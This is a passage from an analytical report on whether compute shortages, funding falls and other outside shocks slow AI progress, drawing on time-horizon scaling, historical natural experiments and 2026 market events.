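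The researchers then fitted lines with a single shared slope to 30 data points on logarithmic scales. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, the slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text instead of giving larger models more. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could produce an equally good model, R² rose to 0.949. They estimated ε at about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute with no change in methods lengthens the horizon by 37%.

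Two families are a small sample, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the fit improved slightly, to 0.972, but the expected delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Their main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% success would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen after the slowdown begins.

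The forecast already looks too slow. The best models had reached about 16 hours by May 2026, as far as METR could measure. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away. Even if each doubling took seven months, models would get there by spring 2028, around the time the slowdown was due to begin.

### Does compute drive the algorithms?

Any two quantities that grow at steady rates are proportional to each other, so the history from 2019 to 2025 can't show that compute caused the horizon to grow. That causal claim depends on the second equation. The Llama and Qwen check tests only how much training compute helps when the methods stay the same, so it doesn't test that equation.

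Another assumption fits the same history. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If they would keep doing so whatever happened to compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only 26%:

| What produces better algorithms | Doubling time if compute growth halves |
|---|---|
| Experiments alone | 14 months |
| Experiments and a growing research staff | About 13 months |
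| Neither, because methods improve at their own pace | 9.5 months |

The middle row comes from an appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add research labour. With estimates for OpenAI, their formula becomes:

growth of horizon = 0.45 × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of labour)

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This estimate measures labour by head count, but AI now does part of the work. If AI assistance made effective labour grow fivefold a year, the slowdown would be about a third. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main result would no longer hold if AI could speed up research without more compute.

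Capability also affects compute, because successful models bring in money to buy more of it. The two would rise together even if compute mattered less than the theory implies. This is a serious problem for the link between experiments and better algorithms. It is less of a problem for ε, because Meta and Alibaba had no reason to wait for a small model to succeed before training the larger one alongside it.

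Kaplan concludes that better methods account for most recent gains, and METR found that training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's speed-up. Both findings concern training compute, so they don't necessarily contradict Whitfill and colleagues. Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, which may be how they found the better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The theory would be wrong if a developer's methods kept improving quickly for a long time while its compute for experiments stayed the same.

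Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have each published their company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This loss doesn't include gains from reinforcement learning, so they can't explain a fall in it. More compute or better methods still can, and separating their effects requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

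### Comparing models within one family

Ho and colleagues also used model families to separate methods from compute. They assume:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. All models in a family have the same b, so the slope of their capability against compute gives k. They then used k to calculate b for every frontier model and measured how fast b rose. They excluded distilled models, which benefit from compute outside their own training runs.

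On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute, which is the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's and each with four models. The result depends heavily on which one supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency (95% interval) |
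|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7 to 50) |

The range from 1 to 50 covers the lowest to the highest ends of these intervals. It is so wide because k affects the answer twice. If k is lower, compute explains less of the progress, so methods must explain a larger rise in b. The formula then divides that larger rise by the smaller k and puts the result in an exponent. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold is no more precise, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

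The expected harm from a shortage also depends on the slope. A slope of 0.168 equals about 4 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5. With the smaller slope, halving a developer's training compute would lower its ECI score by 2.8 points instead of 4.5.

Both calculations assume that k is the same for a small model as for a frontier one. If better methods help large training runs more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, no single efficiency figure applies to all runs.

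Ho and colleagues calculate that with training compute held fixed, better methods would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, roughly half the actual pace. This calculation splits past progress between compute and methods, but it doesn't show whether the methods would have been found without a growing number of experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' second equation implies that if compute for experiments stopped growing too, the gains from methods would dwindle. To choose between the two predictions, we need an event that changed the supply of compute for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

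### Universities' first computers

The arrival of computers at American universities is the best historical parallel. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026 draft) traces 2,200 installations at 184 universities up to 1971. Early machines cost so much that when a university got one often depended on a donation or a special grant. New York University got a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, and the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. Until the late 1960s, researchers could hardly use any computer except their own university's.

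The economists also had to decide which subjects stood to gain most from computing power. They counted how many papers in each subject from 1940 to 1944 mentioned calculation by hand or with mechanical aids, because a later boom could not have changed those figures. Sorting subjects by how much they used computers would have been circular, since a booming subject uses more of everything.

They combined the two sources of variation in a triple-difference design:

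effect = (change in calculation-heavy subjects − change in other subjects, at universities with a new computer) − (the same difference at universities still waiting)

Suppose that after a university gets a computer, its calculation-heavy subjects publish 40% more papers and its other subjects 20% more. At a university still waiting for one, the increases are 15% and 5%. The gap between subjects is 20 points at the first university and 10 at the second, so the estimated effect of the computer is 10 points. Comparing subjects within a university removes the effect of anything that helped the whole campus, such as a rich donor, while comparing universities removes the effect of anything that helped calculation-heavy subjects everywhere, such as Cold War spending on physics.

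Ten years after a university got a computer, its calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences published about 15% more papers than the others, relative to universities that did not yet have one, and their papers drew about 22% more citations. In the social sciences, the figures were 10% and 32%. The life and health sciences showed no clear effect, and the amount of calculation they did in wartime also did not predict well how much they later used computers.

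A university that hired several numerical physicists in the same year it bought a computer could still bias the study's result. But such hiring could explain the whole result only if it happened at about the same time as the computer's arrival at many universities.

In the draft, a standard regression gave effects with the wrong sign because its comparison group included universities that already had computers and whose output was still rising. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore compared each university only with those still waiting for a computer. Analysts would face the same problem if they studied AI developers that received new chips at different times.

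The percentages don't apply to AI, because a first computer makes new kinds of calculation possible, while 10% more chips mostly allow more of the same kind. The design applies better, so a good study of a chip shortage would measure how much each developer or research team relied on compute before the shortage, then check whether the most reliant ones fell behind.

### The Bitcoin blackout

In April 2021, Bitcoin lost about a quarter of its computing power because of a flood in a coal mine. That computing power comes from miners, who run computers that compete to solve puzzles. The winner adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record. On April 10, the flood trapped 21 people in the mine, which is in Xinjiang, in western China. The local government ordered safety inspections, several power plants shut down, and the region's Bitcoin miners had too little electricity from April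 16 to 22.

Nobody can count the miners' machines, but Scharnowski and Shi (2026), in *Bitcoin blackout*, could calculate the network's total power from how long each block took:

guesses per second = 2³² × puzzle difficulty ÷ seconds between blocks

The difficulty didn't change during those weeks, so slower blocks meant less computing power. That power fell 24%, from about 170 to 130 quintillion guesses a second, and was back near its old level the week after.

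Scharnowski and Shi compared Bitcoin with Ada, a cryptocurrency that uses very little electricity. The two had moved closely together before the blackout. During the blackout, Bitcoin's fees as a share of the money sent rose by about 127% relative to Ada's, and fewer transactions went through. The disruption to Bitcoin also unsettled the market for Ada, so the comparison probably understates some of the damage.

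The flood is close to an ideal compute shock because it had nothing to do with Bitcoin's success, its date is known, outsiders could measure the loss, and the power came back. Scharnowski and Shi contrast it with blackouts in Iran, which some people blamed on Bitcoin mining. In that case, growth in computing may have caused the electricity shortage.

The same blackout would barely change AI scores. A developer that lost 24% of its computing power for seven days would lose 1.7 days of work. At a rate of 14 ECI points a year, that is less than 0.1 points. Bitcoin's output falls within minutes of a power cut, but an AI developer can reschedule its experiments and still release its next model on time.

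An outage lasting several months at one developer's main site would be far more informative. AI data centres are now large enough for a local failure to matter that much. The idle Bitcoin machines had used about two gigawatts, while SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is building as much as three gigawatts of AI computing, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

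### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic had made sessions use up the limits faster at peak hours and had stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, says the company did this to free computing power for other work, and that several leading developers feared they had bought too little of it.

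They had underestimated demand. Four million developers were using OpenAI's coding assistant each week. Lennart Heim, an expert on AI policy, told Scientific American that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, companies need nearly 100 times the compute. The makers of chips, memory and gas turbines can't expand nearly that fast.

The shortage was therefore endogenous. Better models attracted more users, and serving them took up the chips. As with the chip controls, fast progress alone doesn't show the effect of scarcity, so the combination of rising benchmark scores and high chip prices in 2026 wouldn't establish that scarcity does no harm. It also wouldn't establish Albergotti's suggestion that scarcity could help innovation by forcing companies to focus, though that may be true.

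The number of chips buyers end up with helps to distinguish the two kinds of shortage. Prices rise in both, but buyers get fewer chips than before when supply fails and more when demand surges, though still fewer than they want. The leading developers were in the second position in 2026. Some outside events also added to the strain, and Albergotti mentions the war in Iran. AI progress didn't cause the war, but researchers can't use prices alone to separate the war's effect from that of the surge in demand.

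#### Rental prices as a measure of scarcity

Prices also disagree about how scarce chips were:

- Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).
- In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)).
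- In November, contract prices for Nvidia's newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell by 10%. According to figures from SemiAnalysis that 凤凰网 cites, it was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts.
- SpaceX cut its prices for small groups of recent Nvidia chips by up to 35%, also according to SemiAnalysis (自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026)).

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that there are now two markets, with prices falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections, while large, well-connected clusters were still getting much more expensive. Musk rents out chips and wants to rent more, so he isn't neutral. But frontier developers train on large clusters, and an average price that includes small ones could easily mislead us about the price of large ones.

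If the price of compute rose by 20%, a developer with a fixed budget could buy 17% less. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, that would put the developer 48 days behind, and in Whitfill and colleagues' theory its time horizon would eventually fall behind by the same amount. The largest developers probably avoided most of this delay. For much of 2026, they and the big cloud companies had reserved nearly all new capacity under contracts of up to five years, and newer AI companies had to compete for the rest.

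#### Who went without

Heim mentions reports that AI developers use around 60% of their compute for research and development, which leaves 40% for customers. If a developer has 10% less compute than it planned and takes the whole cut from the customers' share, that share falls by 25%. If it takes the whole cut from research and development, the compute for that work falls by 17%.

Usage limits and the closure of Sora suggest that customers bore much of the computing shortage in 2026. Musk was looking for outside chips to answer Grok users' questions so SpaceX could reserve its Colossus 2 data centre for training. An analyst who measured the shortage by customers' complaints could therefore greatly overestimate its effect on the next models.

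By late November the shortage was easing, at least for smaller buyers. Of two articles in The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups were quietly looking for others to rent their servers. According to 自由時報, Anthropic was planning to give up about 50,000 rented H200s. The end of the shortage isn't a clean test either, because prices fall both when new data centres open and when buyers have less to spend, as they may after a fall in AI shares.

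Part of the new supply did have an outside cause. A US export rule forced foreign customers to give up about 300 megawatts of rented computing power, which is now available to new tenants. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, expects such curbs on Chinese companies to leave more chips for American developers. But 300 megawatts is only a tenth of SpaceX's three gigawatts. As with the bans on chip sales, any gain for American developers would also affect the gap between the countries, making it a poor measure of what Chinese developers lost.

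A better test would follow the university study and rank developers by how much of their planned compute they had secured before the shortage began. If compute matters as much as Whitfill and colleagues think, the developers that had secured the smallest share should have fallen behind during 2026. But the most promising developers also found it easiest to raise money and sign long contracts, and they would probably have pulled ahead anyway.

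Comparing teams within one company would largely avoid that problem. Teams that need large experiments should lose more from a shortage than teams that mostly write code or analyse existing models. Outsiders don't have the data for this, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Regular snapshots, broken down by type of research, would show whether a shortage had reached the researchers.

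## Funding shocks, from the Lighthill report to the fall in AI shares in 2026

AI developers can only use computing power that somebody is willing to pay for. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and by early December weaker companies were struggling to raise money. The largest companies do not seem to have cut their spending plans. If the fall slows AI progress, the effect probably won't appear in released models before the second half of 2027. Older funding shocks are a poor guide to the size of this effect, because nobody has properly measured how Britain's funding cuts in the 1970s affected AI research.

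### From share prices to models

A fall in share prices does not reduce the cash a company already has, but the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount when it next needs money. Higher interest rates also make borrowing more expensive. A company that raises less may order fewer chips and data centres and hire fewer people. It then has less computing power for experiments and training, which later makes its models worse than they would have been.

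Ordering and building take up most of the delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre and two to three for a very large one. The other delays in this table are rough guesses:

| Step | Likely delay |
|---|---|
| Investors and lenders offer less money, or charge more for it | Days to 3 months |
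| The company changes its orders and hiring | 3 to 12 months, or longer with large reserves |
| Orders turn into working computers | 6 months in an existing building, 1 to 3 years in a new one |
| The change in computing power affects released models | 6 to 12 months |

The shortest delays add up to 15 months for chips in existing buildings and 21 months for new data centres, which, counting from October 2026, run to early 2028 and mid-2028. A developer running out of cash could cancel experiments or give up rented chips within weeks, which might affect its models from the second half of 2027. A hiring freeze can also start at once, but its effect comes later because new researchers take time to become useful.

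Projects that are nearly finished will mostly go ahead. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between completing a data centre's roof and switching on the first computers. A building that got its roof in mid-October 2026 should open around mid-March 2027, if its owner can still pay for the chips.

### The autumn of 2026

The trouble started in the debt market. According to Parekh, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and only $23 billion in September, before share prices peaked. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* reports that several data-centre companies delayed or withdrew their share listings in early October. Investors moved into chipmakers and the largest cloud companies, which seemed safer, and later sold those too.

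The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, was up 18.7% for the year at its October peak. By November 20 it was down more than 2% for the year, a fall of over 17% from the peak. It lost 10% in that last week alone, its worst week since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) puts the loss at over $4 trillion, and *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (AFP, 2026) reports a drop of 5.28% on the Friday. The PHLX index of chip stocks did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

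In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, it had lowered those figures to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had reduced their commitments during the sell-off. The company was still struggling to close the round in early December, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). The $10 billion reduction would cover about ten weeks of operating losses at OpenAI's recent rate of $13.5 billion a quarter. But the company had raised $122 billion earlier in the year and forecast revenue of $105 billion for 2027, so the smaller target would not necessarily force it to cut research.

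Meta's difficulty was its cash flow. On October 30 the credit rating agency S&P changed its outlook on the company from stable to negative but kept its rating at AA-. S&P forecast that Meta's capital spending would rise from $140 billion in 2026 to $252 billion in 2028, and that its free cash flow would total negative $132 billion over the three years, according to *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026). Four days before the outlook change, Meta had announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, about $35 billion of it immediately, according to *Meta to raise up to $95 billion in equity* (Reuters, 2026).

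Anthropic listed its shares during the worst week of the fall. It raised more than $93 billion, the largest such offering ever, although the share price soon dropped below the $80 at which trading began (Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). If all the new money went to the company, its reserves would cover over five years of computing at the current rate of spending. But if that spending kept growing fourfold a year, the reserves would last only 19 months, instead of the 15 calculated earlier. Developers that grow this fast need to raise money repeatedly, even after a record share sale.

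### Which spending plans had changed

By early December, the companies that depended most on outside money had changed their plans:

| Plan | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's fundraising | A third smaller and still open |
| OpenAI's share listing | Now due in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026 |
| Listings by Firmus Grid, AirTrunk and SB Energy | Delayed or withdrawn |
| Nvidia's financial support for customers | Nvidia promised to be more selective |
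| Amazon's spending for 2026 | $220 billion, no known cut |
| Alphabet's spending for 2026 | Up to $205 billion, no known cut |
| Microsoft's spending for 2026 | About $170 billion, and due to grow faster |
| Meta's spending for 2026 | Up to $145 billion, no known cut |
| SpaceX's spending for 2026 | Up to $88 billion, no known cut |

The five spending figures, which total $828 billion, come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The companies gave them in late October, before the worst of the fall and too late in the year for their spending to change much. Their plans for 2027 will be more informative. Every company except Microsoft invested more in the third quarter than it earned in cash from its operations, so these companies are less protected from investors' moods than they used to be.

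Developers and local authorities had also stopped or delayed many data centres, but share prices can't explain most of those cases. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment stopped between July and September, before the Nasdaq peaked. iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026) cites a count of at least 47 large US projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, and attributes the problems to power supplies and permits as well as money. It also says Anthropic could cancel a $45 billion contract if the British company Nscale can't finance a site in West Virginia.

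Analysts' forecasts have moved further than companies' plans. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of spending by neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion for the years to 2030. It cut its forecasts of Microsoft's and Amazon's data-centre spending by only 11% and 2%. The analysts cited expensive credit, but also building delays, permits and the November elections, so the revision doesn't measure the effect of funding alone.

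### Will the fall slow AI?

People who expect a slowdown argue that AI depends on investment more than most technologies do. In a discussion on Todd's newsletter, a reader points out that a burst bubble would interrupt growth in computing power and in the number of people entering the field, whereas Apple could have kept improving the iPhone with its own cash. The reply was that this is true if investment falls a lot and stays down, but that shares can crash without investment falling much.

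Croucher takes the second view further and argues that the sell-off reflected doubts about how companies finance AI, not about AI itself. Lenders and shareholders may have paid too much for their claims on future profits, but a lower price for those claims doesn't make a model worse. The telecom boom of the late 1990s ended in many bankruptcies, yet demand eventually caught up and other companies used the networks. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because optical fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value within several years.

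A fall in AI shares could help some developers. If neoclouds have built too much, or their weaker customers drop out, chips become cheaper to rent. The market strategist Ed Yardeni expects the strongest companies to keep borrowing and spending while weaker neoclouds pull back (reported in Ma 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). Leading developers could then take over the capacity that others give up. Epoch AI warns that this works only for a few years, until the leading developers use so much of the world's computing power that their use can't grow faster than the total supply.

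The Nasdaq also fell by about a third in 2022, and AI investment boomed the following year because of ChatGPT. But a frontier training run at the time cost around $100 million, which a large company could easily pay from its profits. Developers now need so much more money that a similar fall in share prices could do more harm.

For now the evidence favours the second view, at least for the largest companies and for models due in the next year. Work on METR's time horizon suggested that over a longer period progress depends on how fast computing power grows, so progress could slow even if no one cuts spending. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to double their annual spending between 2026 and 2030, to about $2 trillion, or growth of 19% a year. If chips also delivered 40% more computing power per dollar each year, the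 computing power companies buy would grow about 1.7-fold a year. That would be slower than the 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024 that Epoch AI finds in the computing power of AI chips sold.

But we can't blame this expected slowdown on the fall in shares. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) shows that forecasters in October already expected spending growth to slow to 27% in 2027, even though the forecast for that year had more than doubled in twelve months.

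### What moved the share prices

Share prices reflect investors' expectations of AI revenue, so they are partly a forecast of the progress we want to explain. If investors sold because they had learned that models would improve more slowly or earn less, the fall would be endogenous, and slower progress in 2027 would follow it without being caused by it.

Some of the bad news in 2026 was about AI demand. In October, Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* pointed to slower growth in spending on tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Brad Conger, an investment manager quoted in Institutional Investor, thinks no single event triggered the fall in AI shares and that people realised their expectations had been too high.

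Other causes had less to do with AI. The US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and the yield on ten-year government bonds was near 5%. Earnings of $100 expected in ten years are worth $46.30 today if investors require a return of 8% a year, and $42.20 if they require 9%. That is a fall of 9%, with no change in what investors expect from AI.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms also contributed to the fall, because it made limits on data centres more likely. Then Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a personal scandal. Nvidia's shares had closed at $173.73 the day before and dropped as low as $125 while he was away. They rose by 30% on the day he came back. If they started that day near their low, they recovered about three-quarters of the loss. The whole market seems to have rebounded that day, though, so a fair estimate of the effect of his return would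 subtract the gains of other chipmakers.

Economists separate such causes by looking at narrow time windows. The Federal Reserve announces its decisions at a set minute, so an analyst can compare prices ten minutes before with prices twenty minutes after. Prices already include whatever investors expected, and other important news rarely arrives in the same half hour. The change in short-term interest rates in that window measures the surprise, and the change in AI shares measures their response. Over many announcements, this gives:

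part of the fall due to rates = response per point of surprise × total surprise during the autumn

For example, if AI shares usually drop 1.5% when interest rates are set 0.1 points higher than expected, and the autumn's surprises add up to 0.3 points, then interest rates account for about 4.5 points of the 17% fall. The analyst can treat earnings reports, election results and Huang's two announcements in the same way. Votes take hours to count, so the election needs a longer window and the estimate is less precise.

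Only some of these parts are useful for testing the effect of funding. An election that makes permits harder to get reduces computing power even if borrowing stays cheap, so an analyst couldn't separate the effect of funding from that of permits. Interest-rate surprises are better, though imperfect. Oxford Economics, whose analysis Ma cites, argues that the AI boom raises chip prices, which keeps inflation and therefore interest rates high. The general level of rates is therefore partly endogenous too, but changes that investors failed to predict in a particular half hour are much less so.

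The next step is to check whether companies that depended more on outside money cut their orders more after these surprises. There are too few frontier developers for this comparison, but iNews24 reports that there are hundreds of neoclouds. An analyst could therefore estimate fairly well how funding affects orders, but would need other evidence for how computing power affects models.

It's also unclear when the fall began. Deutscher cites a report that dates it to August, while Institutional Investor's account starts in early October. The Nasdaq had already fallen 3.2% in July, its worst July in 20 years, but *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) reports that technology shares may have recovered by mid-August. That possible quick recovery makes July a useful placebo test, because a method that finds the July fall cut orders for years ahead is probably wrong.

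### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI research, and it published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of work on practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but found the results of general-purpose robots and the theory behind them deeply disappointing. The main problem was that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has ten billion possible plans after ten steps.

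The council then withdrew most of its support. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, but large-scale funding returned only in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers. People often call the years of low funding after 1973 the first AI winter.

Poor results partly caused the cut, since Lighthill had fair grounds for disappointment. But researchers in other countries faced the same explosion of possibilities, and their governments did not all react the same way. The historian Jon Agar found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and that Lighthill had long believed good research should stay close to practical problems. Particular people and institutions therefore contributed to the harshness of the British cut, which makes comparing countries more useful than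 it first appears.

The United States is a poor comparison group for Britain. From 1969 Congress pushed the Defense Department to fund research with a clear military use, and in 1974 the department's research agency cut university work on speech recognition. If both countries cut funding, the gap between them shows only the effect of Britain's additional cuts.

The evidence on output consists mostly of individual cases. In 1973 an Edinburgh robot called Freddy could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, but the project soon lost its funding. British work continued, and in 1977 Edinburgh researchers produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, finished a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to California. His move was a loss for Britain but not for AI as a whole. Because of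 moves like this, a comparison between countries would exaggerate the worldwide damage from funding cuts.

A better study could count each country's papers at the main international AI conference, which took place every two years from 1969. It would have to allow for where each conference was held. The 1971 conference was in London, which presumably raised the number of British papers just before the cut, and the 1975 conference was in Soviet Georgia. Even a clear fall in papers wouldn't show how much AI progress Britain lost in later years.

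### The US tax treatment of research

US firms could once deduct all their research spending from taxable profits in the year they spent the money. A 2017 law ended this starting in 2022, mainly to make other tax cuts look cheaper. Firms then had to spread the deduction for research, including software development, over five years if the work was done in the US and fifteen if it was done abroad.

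Before 2022, a firm with revenue of $100 million that spent all of it on research in the US had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $10 million in the first year, so it owed 21% of the other $90 million, or $18.9 million, although it had only broken even. Deductions eventually catch up if spending stays flat, but not if the firm triples its research spending every year, because its deductions then equal only about a fifth of each year's spending. The rule was therefore hardest on fast-growing firms that had enough revenue to owe tax.

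Mary Cowx, Rebecca Lester and Michelle Nessa measured the effect on public companies in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*. Taxes paid rose by an average of about 12 percentage points as a share of profit. The most research-intensive firms cut research spending by about $12 billion in the first year, which is less than 2% of the roughly $690 billion that US businesses spent on research in 2022. Total spending still rose from about $600 billion in 2021, so the cut can't be detected without a comparison group.

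The timing of the rule had nothing to do with AI, but interest rates also rose and technology shares fell in 2022. Those changes would also have hurt research-intensive firms more, so the tax effect could be smaller than the estimate. Many firms also expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect, which would have delayed their response.

In July 2025, Congress restored the full immediate deduction for US research, backdated to January. The same law let firms write off new equipment at once, including data-centre chips, and AI spending was already booming. A rise in research after July 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the research deduction had an effect. Companies must still spread the deduction for research abroad over fifteen years, so a better test is whether the same companies moved research back to the US.

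### What to look for, and when

If the 2026 fall in AI shares affects AI progress, the effect should appear first in companies' spending plans. The largest companies usually announce their plans for the new year in late January and early February. In October, Slok and colleagues put forecast spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $892 billion for 2026 and $1,131 billion for 2027. If the companies' plans for 2027 are well below that forecast, and the shortfall is mostly at those with the weakest cash flow, funding is a likely cause. If Microsoft, which has stronger cash flow than Meta, cuts as deeply, weaker demand or permit problems would be more plausible.

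The first half of 2027 should also show whether OpenAI completes its fundraising and listing, and what interest rates lenders demand from neoclouds. Chip sales will react later because buyers have ordered far ahead. Micron, a large maker of memory chips, has already sold 75% of what it can produce in 2027. At the recent pace, the computing power of chips sold doubles every nine months. If the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2027 is much less than twice that sold in the last quarter of 2026, either buyers have slowed or suppliers have run into limits. Rental prices would help distinguish the two.

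The effects of a funding cut would show up last in the models themselves. Suppose a developer has to cut its computing budget from $40 billion to $30 billion, and its training compute also falls by a quarter. By the rough conversion used earlier, its next model would score 1.9 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than it otherwise would, a loss of about seven weeks of progress. That difference is well within the margin of error for a single model. To detect it, an analyst would have to follow several releases from late 2027 onwards and compare developers that needed outside money with ones that could pay from profits, such as Google.

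Cancelled data centres would affect models from the middle of 2028, but growth in computing power might slow then anyway. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build the extra capacity. A slowdown in 2028 would be evidence of an effect from the fall in shares only if it was larger than these longer building times would explain, and if it was worst at the companies that lost their funding in 2026.

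## What the cases share, and how to design a test

Nobody has yet measured convincingly how much an outside event changed the pace of AI progress. The reasons differ from case to case:

| Event | Who was affected | Possible comparison | Surprise? | Delay | Outcome measured | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, from 2022 | Chinese developers | American developers, or Chinese ones with licences | Partly; some stockpiled | A year or more | Gap in benchmark scores | Copying and other catching up |
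| US export rule, 2007 | Chinese importers of 59 product types | Importers of 18 types dropped from the draft | No; draft a year earlier | Up to two years | Research spending and patents | Tax breaks and patent subsidies |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Users in Italy | Programmers in other European countries | Yes | Days | Activity on GitHub | Holidays |
| Fable 5 suspension, 2026 | All users of the model | Users of Opus 4.8 | Yes | Hours | Merged code changes | Early users differed from others |
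| GDPR, 2018 | EU firms | US firms | No; two years' notice | Up to two years | Data stored and computing used | Moves to other cloud providers |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | All large frontier developers | None | No | Unknown | Training compute below 10²⁶ | More efficient methods |
| First university computers | Calculation-heavy subjects | Other subjects, and universities still waiting | No | Up to ten years | Papers and citations | Hiring at the same time |
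| Bitcoin blackout, 2021 | Bitcoin miners | The cryptocurrency Ada | Yes | Minutes | Fees and transactions | Other news about Bitcoin |
| Chip shortage, 2026 | Nearly all developers | Developers with earlier contracts | Partly | Months | Rental prices and usage limits | AI's own success |
| Fall in AI shares, 2026 | Developers that need outside money | Developers with large profits | Mostly | 15 months or more | Spending plans | Weaker demand, or permits |
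| Lighthill cuts, 1973 | British researchers | Researchers elsewhere | Partly | Years | Individual projects and careers | Disappointing results |
| US research tax rule, 2022 | Research-heavy US firms | Other US firms | No; passed in 2017 | Under a year | Research spending | Higher interest rates |

Only for the chip controls did anyone measure what AI models can do.

The cleanest shocks were short and small. Italy's ban lasted four weeks, the Fable 5 suspension 18 days and the Bitcoin blackout seven days. The larger events either hit nearly every developer, like the shortage, or gave companies years to prepare, like the GDPR and the tax rule. Their size probably explains both problems. A government that wants to change a whole industry usually has to pass a law first, and companies can start preparing when they see the draft. A large earthquake comes without warning, but it would leave few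 unaffected developers for comparison.

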